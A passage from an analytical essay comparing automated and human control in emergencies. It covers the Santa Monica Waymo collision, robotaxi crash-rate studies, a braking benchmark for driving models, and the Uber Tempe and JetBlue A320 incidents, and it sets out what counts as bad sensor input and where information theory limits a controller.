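But the comparison appears to give the human the same approach speed as the machine. Suppose the human had approached more slowly, with the same response time and the girl appearing at the same distance. If the response took one second, the human in the comparison covered 7.60 metres before braking and 1.16 metres while braking, so the girl must have appeared 8.76 metres from the point of impact.

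| Human's approach speed | Distance covered before braking | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 7.60 m | 1.16 m | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 6.71 m | 2.06 m | Hits at about 8 mph |
| 12 mph | 5.36 m | 3.40 m | Stops 1.6 m short |

The result at 12 mph does not depend on the assumed response time of one second. For a response time of *T* seconds, the slower driver stops short whenever

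5.36*T* + 1.80 < 7.60*T* + 1.16

which is true for any *T* above about 0.28 seconds. Human drivers take longer than that even when they expect the event. In this case, then, approaching 5 mph more slowly would have protected the girl better than responding a quarter of a second sooner. This supports Koopman's argument that a careful driver would have adjusted before she appeared.

An ordinary driver might not have slowed to 12 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs of the University of San Francisco points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. The Waymo car may therefore have done better than a typical driver but worse than a careful one.

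The official investigations have not settled the matter. The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 3 March 2026, draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the car itself. It gives the approach speed, the girl's path and the conditions, which were clear, dry and light, but no timings or impact speed. It does not compare the car with a human driver or name a probable cause.

NHTSA's separate investigation gives more weight to the surroundings. According to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, the agency's documents mention a crossing guard, several children and double-parked vehicles. NHTSA initially said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, using video, places her between two cars queued at a stop sign. In both accounts, a driver had reason to expect children. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, published in The Straits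 Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but gives no outcome.

### Crash rates on the road

One collision is not enough to judge how a system performs in general. The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

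The main difficulty was that companies had to report almost every contact to NHTSA, including very minor scrapes, while people leave more than half of all crashes unreported to police. The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all operators of highly automated vehicles. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not really crashes, along with two that had no usable description.

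The researchers read the company's description of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same incident in an ordinary car. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction: 60 to 75 per cent).

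Waymo's own published comparison covers 170.7 million driverless miles to December 2025 and focuses on more serious outcomes. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 92 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The table compares the two sources. Each cell gives Waymo's rate per million miles, the human rate and the difference.

| Area | All police-reportable crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (IIHS) | Injury crashes (Waymo's own figures) |
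|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 v 4.63 (−76%) | 0.25 v 1.33 (−81%) | 0.58 v 1.98 (−71%) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 v 2.40 (−35%) | 0.31 v 1.27 (−76%) | 0.77 v 7.47 (−90%) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 v 4.01 (−71%) | 0.39 v 1.73 (−77%) | 0.90 v 2.50 (−64%) |
| Austin | 3.60 v 3.48 (+3%) | 0 v 1.42 | 0.65 v 3.34 (−80%) |
| All four | 1.28 v 4.06 (−68%) | 0.28 v 1.49 (−81%) | 0.71 v 3.90 (−82%) |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds the Austin figure for all crashes to 4 per cent higher. That figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the cars are worse there.

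The overall injury reductions are close, at 81 and 82 per cent, but the city figures behind them differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is almost six times the IIHS rate. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes it assumes go unreported, but that explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the gap must come from other choices. Waymo gives extra weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, and the two sources define the city's area differently. But in Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo reports a smaller advantage for itself than the IIHS figures imply.

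Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city would lower the IIHS figure for all crashes only slightly, from 68 to about 67 per cent, so the mix of cities does not explain the result. The IIHS study does not adjust for the mix of streets within each city, which might explain part of it.

Teoh and colleagues are open about several other limits:

- Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the period studied. The researchers removed freeway crashes and mileage from the human figures too, so the result applies only to other roads.
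- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes, 31 of 64, were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any better driving.
- Deciding what a reasonable person would report is a matter of judgement. The researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, which should make the result conservative.
- Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the result cannot be extended to other companies.

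Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from all operators that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. People were hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. They cannot explain the lower overall crash rate, because an empty car can still crash.

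On balance, this evidence favours Waymo over the average driver on the streets it served, but it is much more limited for emergencies like the one in Santa Monica. The IIHS sample has one Waymo crash involving a pedestrian and three involving cyclists, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo's larger dataset provides stronger evidence, with five pedestrian injury crashes compared with the 66 expected from its benchmark, but this result depends on the company's choice of benchmark.

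### Why crash rates do not isolate split-second skill

A crash rate depends on the driver's speed, route, distance from the car ahead, attention and response in an emergency. A machine could do better than people on the first four and no better on the last. It never drinks or falls asleep, which alone would prevent many crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85 per cent below the human rate, as one would expect from a driver that does not fall asleep or speed into a bend.

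Of the 64 Waymo cars involved in crashes, 28 were stationary beforehand and 53 were not the striking vehicle. Some of the stationary cars may have just braked successfully for a hazard, but others were probably waiting at a light when they were hit. The total includes both kinds of case, so we cannot tell from it how often the machine made the right emergency decision.

Rear-end crashes are more informative because they distinguish the vehicle that failed to stop from the one in front. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did, although this figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Across all operators, Jang similarly found about 12 serious rear-end crashes in which a driverless car hit another vehicle for every 100 in which another vehicle hit a driverless car. Among human drivers the two numbers were equal. Either good braking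 or leaving a longer gap would produce this pattern.

If driverless cars often braked for nothing, they should be hit from behind more often than cars driven by people. The IIHS study found that they were hit 40 per cent less often, but the confidence interval runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. Frequent false braking therefore looks unlikely, though a modest amount could go unnoticed because most needless stops don't cause a crash.

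*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark. Waymo's cars may respond better when another driver runs a red light, approach intersections more cautiously, or run fewer red lights themselves. The crash counts cannot separate these explanations.

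Crash rates also leave out dangerous decisions that end safely, such as driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anything. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times, NHTSA began checking whether a software update to 2,895 Waymo vehicles had stopped them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

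Teoh and colleagues add that a vehicle is not necessarily safe just because its crash rate is lower than people's. Their benchmark measures how people drive on average, and they regard how well a person could drive as a separate, equally legitimate question.

### A direct test of emergency braking

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) isolated the emergency decision in *ReactBench-AD* by placing the same hazard in front of six research models and observing what each one did. None of the six is the software in Waymo's cars. Four were vision-language-action models, which adapt a model trained on images and text to plan a vehicle's path. Two were world-action models, which start from a model trained to generate video. Developers hope that such broad training will help with situations that ordinary driving data rarely contain.

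The researchers took real camera recordings of ordinary driving and added a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. They placed each object on the path the recorded car had taken, at the point the car's front bumper would reach in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. Each model planned a path for both the original and edited versions. Because the images differed only in the object and its shadow, any difference between the plans had to come from the object.

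The test used 4,273 scenes, with cars travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. Most of the hazards were avoidable. A car at speed *v* that would reach a stationary object in *τ* seconds must brake at *v*/(2*τ*) to stop in time. At 40 km/h with two seconds left, that is 2.8 metres per second squared, about a third of what a car can manage. Stopping in time was impossible only for the fastest cars with half a second left.

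The objects were also easy to detect. A standard object detector, run separately from the driving models, found them in 99.3 per cent of the edited front-camera images. The table shows how much each model's share of safe plans rose when the object was visible, compared with the plans it made for the empty road. All figures are for objects two seconds ahead, the easiest setting, in the larger of the two sets of scenes.

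| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +8.7 points | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Four of the six models planned almost as if the road were clear. Nvidia's two Alpamayo models did better, although these scenes gave them camera input in an unfamiliar format. In scenes closer to their training data, their lowest rate of unsafe plans was 62 per cent, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead.

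To check whether the models ignored the objects because they looked artificial, Theodoridis and colleagues tested them on 308 real scenes in which a nearly stationary vehicle blocked the road. They changed only the speed reported to the model, so that a collision became imminent. With one second or less to impact, none of the three models produced a safe plan. With 1.5 seconds, at most 1 per cent of the plans were safe, although gentle braking would have been enough.

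The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, which helps locate the fault. In most scenes with an added pedestrian, the text mentioned the pedestrian and included the need to slow or stop, but the planned path did not slow enough. When the researchers explicitly instructed the models to stop immediately, both models' planned paths still led to a collision in most scenes. With stationary cars, the text itself was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 identified the car as stationary in only a third of cases, and usually wrote that it should keep its distance, as if the car were moving.

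Training for ordinary driving may even have made the problem worse. ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each stage of its training. Over these stages, the model's score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its response to the added objects weakened. The benchmark contains few emergencies, so a model can improve its score without learning to handle them, which is another example of the base-rate problem.

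The fault was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers gave ReCogDrive brief extra training (fine-tuning) on edited scenes where the correct response was to brake hard. They mixed in equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes with objects beside the path, so that it would not learn to brake whenever an object looked pasted in. Averaged over all four distances, the gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, while the model's ordinary driving score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which the extra training had not included, with a gain of 28.1 points. In the real scenes with a blocked road, its share of safe plans rose from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent.

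The improvement is large, but a system that still fails in almost half of the real scenes is far from ready for the road. The test is also limited because it scores a single four-second plan, whereas a moving car replans many times and might brake harder a moment later. It covers few kinds of object and essentially one situation, an obstacle close ahead. It had no human comparison group, so it cannot show that people would have done better. It does give reason to doubt that accurate detection leads to correct action. The third premise of the argument from speed, that the machine chooses at least as well as a person, needs its own evidence for each system.

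### Systems built for one emergency

Automatic emergency braking gives clearer evidence about split-second intervention than robotaxis do. A person does all the ordinary driving, and the system acts only when a collision is close, so researchers can compare cars with and without it that have broadly similar drivers.

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, compared crash rates using police reports from 22 American states. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often than the same models without them, and had 56 per cent fewer such crashes with injuries. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often, so part of the benefit probably comes from alerting the driver. Cars with both features were also 20 per cent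 more likely to be hit from behind. Harder or needless braking could explain that increase, but the crash reports are not enough to confirm this.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022) found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. It found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, where speed limits were 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. A larger study by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group of carmakers and US government bodies, found a reduction of only 9 per cent in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Its report, *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025), also found that the reduction in rear-end crashes grew from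 46 per cent in the oldest models to 52 per cent in the newest.

These studies compare drivers who have a machine as backup with drivers who don't. They show that the combination of driver and machine prevents crashes, but not how well the machine would do alone, because the driver still handles most hazards and the system can stay inactive when the evidence is unclear.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, takes that restraint further. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It activates only at almost the last moment when recovery is possible, by which time a pilot aware of the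 danger would normally have acted. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, because frequent false activations might lead pilots to switch it off.

In 2016 a student pilot on a training flight over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying another aircraft, could only tell him over the radio to recover. The jet's automated system pulled it out of the dive. By 2019 Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credited it with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft.

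A count of rescues omits false activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used as an error rate. In the Arizona case, though, the machine almost certainly did better than the pilot, who was unconscious and could not pull up. The task also suits a machine unusually well, because mountains are mapped and don't move, and the correct manoeuvre is nearly always the same. By contrast, a car near a school has to identify what is ahead from sensor readings taken moments before, and choose how to respond to people who may change direction.

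## What counts as bad input

An error in a sensor reading counts as bad input only if the right action for the reported value differs from the right action for the true value. Sensor readings are never exact, so a definition that counted every error would classify all input as bad and be useless.

### Error and effect

With the delays and braking assumed for Santa Monica, a car travelling at 17 mph covers 2.7 metres before the brakes grip and another 4.1 metres before it stops, 6.8 metres in all. If its controller waits until a stationary obstacle is 7 metres away and then brakes fully, the car stops 0.2 metres short of it.

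A sensor that reports 40 metres when the obstacle is 60 metres away is off by 20 metres, but carrying on is right at either distance. If the obstacle is 7 metres away and the sensor reports 9, the error is only 2 metres, but the controller waits when it should brake. If the reading stays 2 metres too high, the car doesn't start responding until the obstacle is 5 metres away, and it hits the obstacle at about 11 mph.

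In symbols, let *x* be the true situation, *x̂* the situation as the data describe it, and *A* the right action for a given situation. The input is bad when

*A*(*x̂*) ≠ *A*(*x*)

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge whether a sensor is good enough, because the effect of an error depends on the situation. A 2-metre error that is harmless on an empty road can cause a collision in a car park. Designers can also make the same error harmless by leaving more room. A controller that began braking at 12 metres would brake whether the reading was 7 or 9 metres.

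### The kinds of bad input

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | The errors lean the same way every time | A sensor mounted one degree off true places a stopped car 100 metres ahead about 1.7 metres to one side, roughly half a lane |
| Noisy | The readings scatter at random | Spray behind a lorry gives a lidar brief reflections that look like a solid object |
| Missing | A reading never arrives, or leaves out the hazard | A Suburban hid the girl in Santa Monica until she stepped out; sun glare can blind a camera, a concern in US investigations of Tesla |
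| Frozen or late | An old value passes for a current one | At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a distance reading that freezes for half a second ends up 5 metres too long |
| Mislabelled | The number is right but its unit or identity is wrong | A controller that takes 17 mph for 17 km/h expects to stop in 1.6 metres instead of 4.1 |
| Accurate but ambiguous | The readings are true but fit two situations that call for different actions | A radar that cannot judge height may get similar echoes from a stopped lorry and a bridge over the road |
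| Outside the design | The readings are true, but the developers made no provision for what they show | An overturned lorry presents its roof to a model that learned only from upright ones |
| Forged | An attacker supplies the data | A false satellite signal gives an aircraft the wrong position |

The track number on the USS Vincennes, in Cox's account, was a mislabelled input. The altitude was correct but belonged to another aircraft.

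Ambiguous data and data the system was not designed for do not fit the definition easily, because nothing in them is false. Ambiguous data is best judged by whether any controller could have chosen well from the same readings. If the radar cannot distinguish a bridge from a lorry, the input is inadequate however good the program is. The overturned lorry is different, because a better program could recognise it from the same picture. The fault there lies in the program, or with whoever allowed it to run where such things happen.

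A runway collision at LaGuardia Airport in New York on 22 March 2026 involved both missing and ambiguous data. The control tower had cleared an airliner to land on a runway and a fire engine to cross it, and both pilots died in the collision. The airport's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and is supposed to warn controllers of a likely collision, but it gave no warning. AVweb's *NTSB: LaGuardia Surface Alert System Did Not Trigger* reports NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy's explanation that vehicles close together were "merging and unmerging near the runway", so the system could not establish a track with high confidence. The fire engine also had no transponder, which could have identified it.

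Each radar return may well have been accurate, but the system had difficulty working out which returns belonged to which vehicle. A system that alerted on weaker tracks would have had a better chance of catching this collision, but it would also have raised more false alarms whenever vehicles bunched together near a runway.

The fire crew also received an ambiguous input. The tower first told the fire engine to stop nine seconds before the cockpit recording ended. *Σύγκρουση αεροσκάφους με πυροσβεστικό όχημα στο αεροδρόμιο LaGuardia* (2026), a summary of the NTSB's preliminary report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, adds that the engine's operator heard "stop stop stop" on the radio but did not realise at first which vehicle the controller meant.

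### Forged positions in the air

Satellite navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them out, and the receiver usually shows that it has lost its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver may keep showing a position that looks normal but is wrong. Most affected airliners are flying near conflict zones where armed forces are trying to disrupt the navigation of drones and missiles, and are not the intended target.

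The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, reported in early 2025 that the rate of spoofing incidents rose by 500 per cent from 2023 to 2024, though part of that rise may come from crews learning to recognise and report spoofing. Governments around the Baltic Sea told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025. That figure includes both jamming and spoofing, and most of those flights will have lost satellite navigation at worst.

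False terrain warnings are one of the more serious effects of forging an aircraft's position or height. An airliner's terrain warning system compares these with a stored map of the ground and warns the crew to pull up if they are heading for a mountain. Forged data can trigger this warning over the sea or at cruising altitude. This is a clear case of bad input, because the map and the comparison are both sound.

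Regulators and manufacturers tell crews to brief for interference before entering an affected area, compare the satellite position with ground beacons and the aircraft's inertial sensors, report problems to air traffic control and be ready to navigate without satellites. Terrain warnings are harder to advise on because crews are normally meant to climb at once, and a crew that stops to check a genuine warning may hit the ground. Some manufacturers' procedures let a crew that is certain it is well above all terrain switch off the map-based warnings. Warnings based on the aircraft's measured height above the ground keep working. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, warned in its 2024 report on spoofing that repeated false alarms could teach pilots to distrust real ones.

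The crew can use this advice because the system only warns them, and at cruising altitude they usually have time to compare instruments. If the aircraft pulled up automatically in response to the same forged position, the system would have to make that comparison itself before moving the controls.

### Faults that training leaves behind

A controller that receives bad input at run time works again once the input improves, as when someone cleans the lens or the aircraft leaves the spoofed area. Bad training data cause a more lasting fault, which every vehicle running the program shares, even on a clear day with perfect sensors.

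A controller's error comes from bad input if the same program would have acted correctly with perfect readings. Otherwise, the fault is in the program, though bad training data may have caused it.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, lists three ways training data can go wrong in its *Data Safety Guidance* (2026): bias, poisoning and omission. Poisoning means someone has deliberately planted misleading examples. Omission is probably the most familiar problem in driving data, where either scenes or their labels can be missing.

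In 2020, Brad Dwyer of Roboflow, a company that sells tools for preparing image data, checked by hand all 15,000 images in a widely copied collection of street scenes released by the online school Udacity. People had labelled the images by drawing boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Dwyer found problems in 4,986 images (33 per cent), including thousands of unlabelled vehicles and hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians. In 217 images, none of the objects were labelled.

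Omitting the box around a pedestrian in a training image does more harm than omitting the whole image. Training penalises the model for detecting the unlabelled pedestrian, which pushes it towards treating such people as background. A few random omissions may do little damage, because thousands of correct examples outweigh them. But if the labellers regularly skipped people who were partly hidden, the model would learn to miss them consistently.

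Dwyer's count does not show how much worse a model trained on these images would perform, and his company benefits when people worry about labels. The collection was also mainly a teaching resource. The count shows that problems with labels can go unnoticed in popular data, but it is little evidence about the private data that robotaxi companies use.

Scenes missing from the training data can be just as damaging as missing labels. When Theodoridis and colleagues gave ReCogDrive extra training, its braking improved greatly on the same kind of camera image. The images had already contained enough information, but the model had not learned to use it.

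### Uber at Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The timeline in the NTSB's final report (2019) shows that the car detected her before the impact, though people often cite the crash as a failure to see a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
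|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It changed the classification to unknown, placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
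| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and the steering plan no longer worked |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began to slow |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when the radar first detected her. At that speed, it could have stopped in time by braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.4 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected her more than four seconds before that point, but the car still hit her at 39 mph.

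Two design decisions caused the delay. First, each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go next. It therefore repeatedly treated a person crossing steadily from left to right as a new object, and often predicted that the object would stay where it was. Second, the designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

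To deal with false activations, Uber had also made the system wait one second after detecting an emergency, so that it could check the danger and the operator could take over. The delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. When it began, the car could no longer stop in time, but if the brakes had taken effect immediately, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

More accurate readings would not have fixed either bad decision. The radar and lidar data were good enough for another program to have tracked one object moving steadily towards the car's lane, without identifying it.

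One could reasonably object to this verdict. The part of the software that planned the car's path received a wrong prediction rather than raw radar and lidar data, and by the definition above a wrong prediction is bad input to the planner.

That is true of the planner, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any system. The parts of a program pass results to one another, so nearly every internal mistake becomes bad input to the next part. "Garbage in, garbage out" would then always be true and explain nothing. The 2021 edition of the SCSC's guidance treats data as a contributor to accidents "distinct from software and hardware", and that distinction needs a fixed boundary. For judging a whole system, the sensible boundary is where the readings enter it, with everything computed after that point counted as the system's own work.

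The operator could also have intervened, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as one of the contributing factors, neither of which is a data fault.

### The JetBlue A320 upset

Investigators could trace the fault at Tempe second by second. The cause of the JetBlue incident of 30 October 2025 is still uncertain, but most of the evidence points to a fault inside the aircraft's computers.

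Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected the path, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, by the French investigation bureau BEA. The NTSB's preliminary findings, republished on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), are that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and that 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

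The suspected cause of the drop was an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which turns commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue identified one of these computers as faulty and replaced it. A week after the incident, the NTSB said the drop had probably happened during a switch between ELACs.

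On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In its alert to airlines, Airbus attributed the problem to solar flares and said it affected one type of elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) running software version L104. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify those computers before the next flight. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, gives the number of affected aircraft as around 6,000, most of which were back in service by 1 December.

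In the well-known mechanism Airbus had in mind, a high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip a single bit of memory from 0 to 1 or back. The effect depends on which bit flips. The number 5, stored in eight bits as 00000101, becomes 4 if the last bit flips and 133 if the first one does.

Radiation specialists doubted that the sun was responsible. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), called the word "intense" puzzling because radiation at that altitude was normal that day. A large solar storm raised it to almost ten times normal, but not until 11 November. In Space.com's *Struck by a cosmic ray*, Dyer suggested that the cause was a particle from a distant exploding star, and SIDC also considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause.

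Such a hit can happen without a storm. SIDC quotes an estimate of around 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November event. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about six, or roughly one error a week for each megabyte of memory at cruising altitude. That is a rough figure for unprotected memory, but with thousands of airliners in the air, bit flips should be routine.

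If they are routine, it is more useful to ask why this one moved the elevators. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, is surprised that the new software had a problem so soon after its release. Daniels, who helped write an aviation software standard, worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. His team kept three copies of every critical value, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 added a function without this protection and without a cross-check by another computer, but says this is a guess.

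Ladkin (2025) points out in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that the emergency order did not require airlines to change any sensor, so the old and new versions received the same range of readings. Whatever made L104 more vulnerable must therefore lie in the computer or its software rather than in the readings. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, could not tell from the order whether the hardware differed as well.

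The evidence for a bit flip is indirect. SIDC reports that Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit flip. This method could miss a cause that was not among the scenarios tested, and Airbus has not published its analysis.

Later official documents are more cautious than the November announcement. The NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026 mentions "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, updated the rules on 8 July and likewise calls a malfunction of the affected ELAC a possible contributing factor. The directive does not mention radiation, but this is weak evidence against Airbus's account, since a directive orders a repair and need not explain the physics. EASA did repeat that, in the worst case,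 an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports the passengers' allegation that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during ELAC switchovers. Their lawyers point out that French experts named a switchover, not radiation, as the likely cause. But the BEA, the French air accident investigator, attributes its short note to information from the American authorities, so it is not an independent finding. The two explanations are also compatible, because radiation could have flipped a bit and caused the fault that triggered the switchover. The NTSB has not published a final report.

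On either explanation, the nose would have dropped even with perfect sensor readings. Airbus was right to refer to corrupted data, but the suspected corruption happened after the readings had entered the computer. In Babbage's terms, the suspected fault was a disturbed figure, not a wrong question. The A380's triple copies are a modern remedy for that kind of fault.

### Where the slogan misleads

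"Garbage in, garbage out" describes the spoofed airliner well, and the LaGuardia warning system fairly well. With better data, both systems could have responded correctly without any change to their programs. The slogan also fits a model that learned from badly labelled scenes, though better sensors would not fix that problem.

"Garbage in, garbage out" is the wrong explanation for the Tempe crash, where the software misused good readings, and probably for the JetBlue incident, where the computer appears to have corrupted its own data. A company that blamed the Tempe crash on bad input might buy a better lidar and keep the software's one-second wait.

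The distinction also affects the argument from bad input. Its second premise is that data in the field are sometimes wrong or missing. LaGuardia and the spoofing reports support that premise, but Tempe does not. Tempe counts against the argument from speed, because the machine had the information in time and still made a worse decision than an attentive driver probably would have.

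## How far bad input limits a controller

Information theory and control theory replace "garbage in, garbage out" with exact, narrower claims. Some limits apply to every possible controller, while others apply only to one that uses the available information poorly.

### No computation adds information

Let *X* be the state of the world, *Y* a sensor reading and *Z* whatever a program computes from that reading. If the program has no other source, *X* can affect *Z* only through *Y*. The data processing inequality then states that

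*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. In words, no computation on a reading can add to the information the reading contains about the world.

Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right half of a road, with equal chances, and a sensor names the correct half 90 per cent of the time. Settling the question takes one bit, and the sensor supplies

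1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

No program that relies on this reading alone will pick the clear half more than 90 per cent of the time, even with a larger neural network or a faster computer. In the extreme case, a stopped lorry and a bridge produce exactly the same radar echo, so the echo carries no information about which of them is ahead.

A controller can still make a good decision after a bad reading, because it rarely has only one reading. It can also use earlier readings, other sensors and prior knowledge, such as a map, and the inequality limits only what it can get from all of these inputs together. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph stays within this limit because it also draws on what it learned from other photographs. That knowledge helps with ordinary scenes and can mislead in unusual ones.

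A decision may also need very little information. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) gives the example of a drone flying among obstacles. The drone can do well with an extremely poor sensor if one fixed sequence of moves always avoids the obstacles, but the same sensor may limit it severely if the gaps could be anywhere.

They turn this into a ceiling on performance. For a single decision, let *q* be the best success rate possible without any sensor and *I* the information the sensor supplies. The success rate *p* of any controller must satisfy

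*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ *I*

In the road example, *q* is 0.5 and *I* is 0.53 bits, so *p* can be at most 0.9, which a controller achieves by following the sensor. Now suppose the left half is clear 95 times in 100. Always swerving left succeeds 95 per cent of the time without a sensor. The best controller ignores this sensor, because even when it reports that the left half is blocked, there is a 68 per cent chance that the left is clear. The formula is too loose to help here, since it allows a success rate of 100 per cent.

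Majumdar and colleagues begin by asking whether a car that has only cameras, the approach Tesla favours, faces a minimum collision rate that Waymo's mix of sensors avoids. They calculated limits for robots doing much smaller tasks, including catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor.

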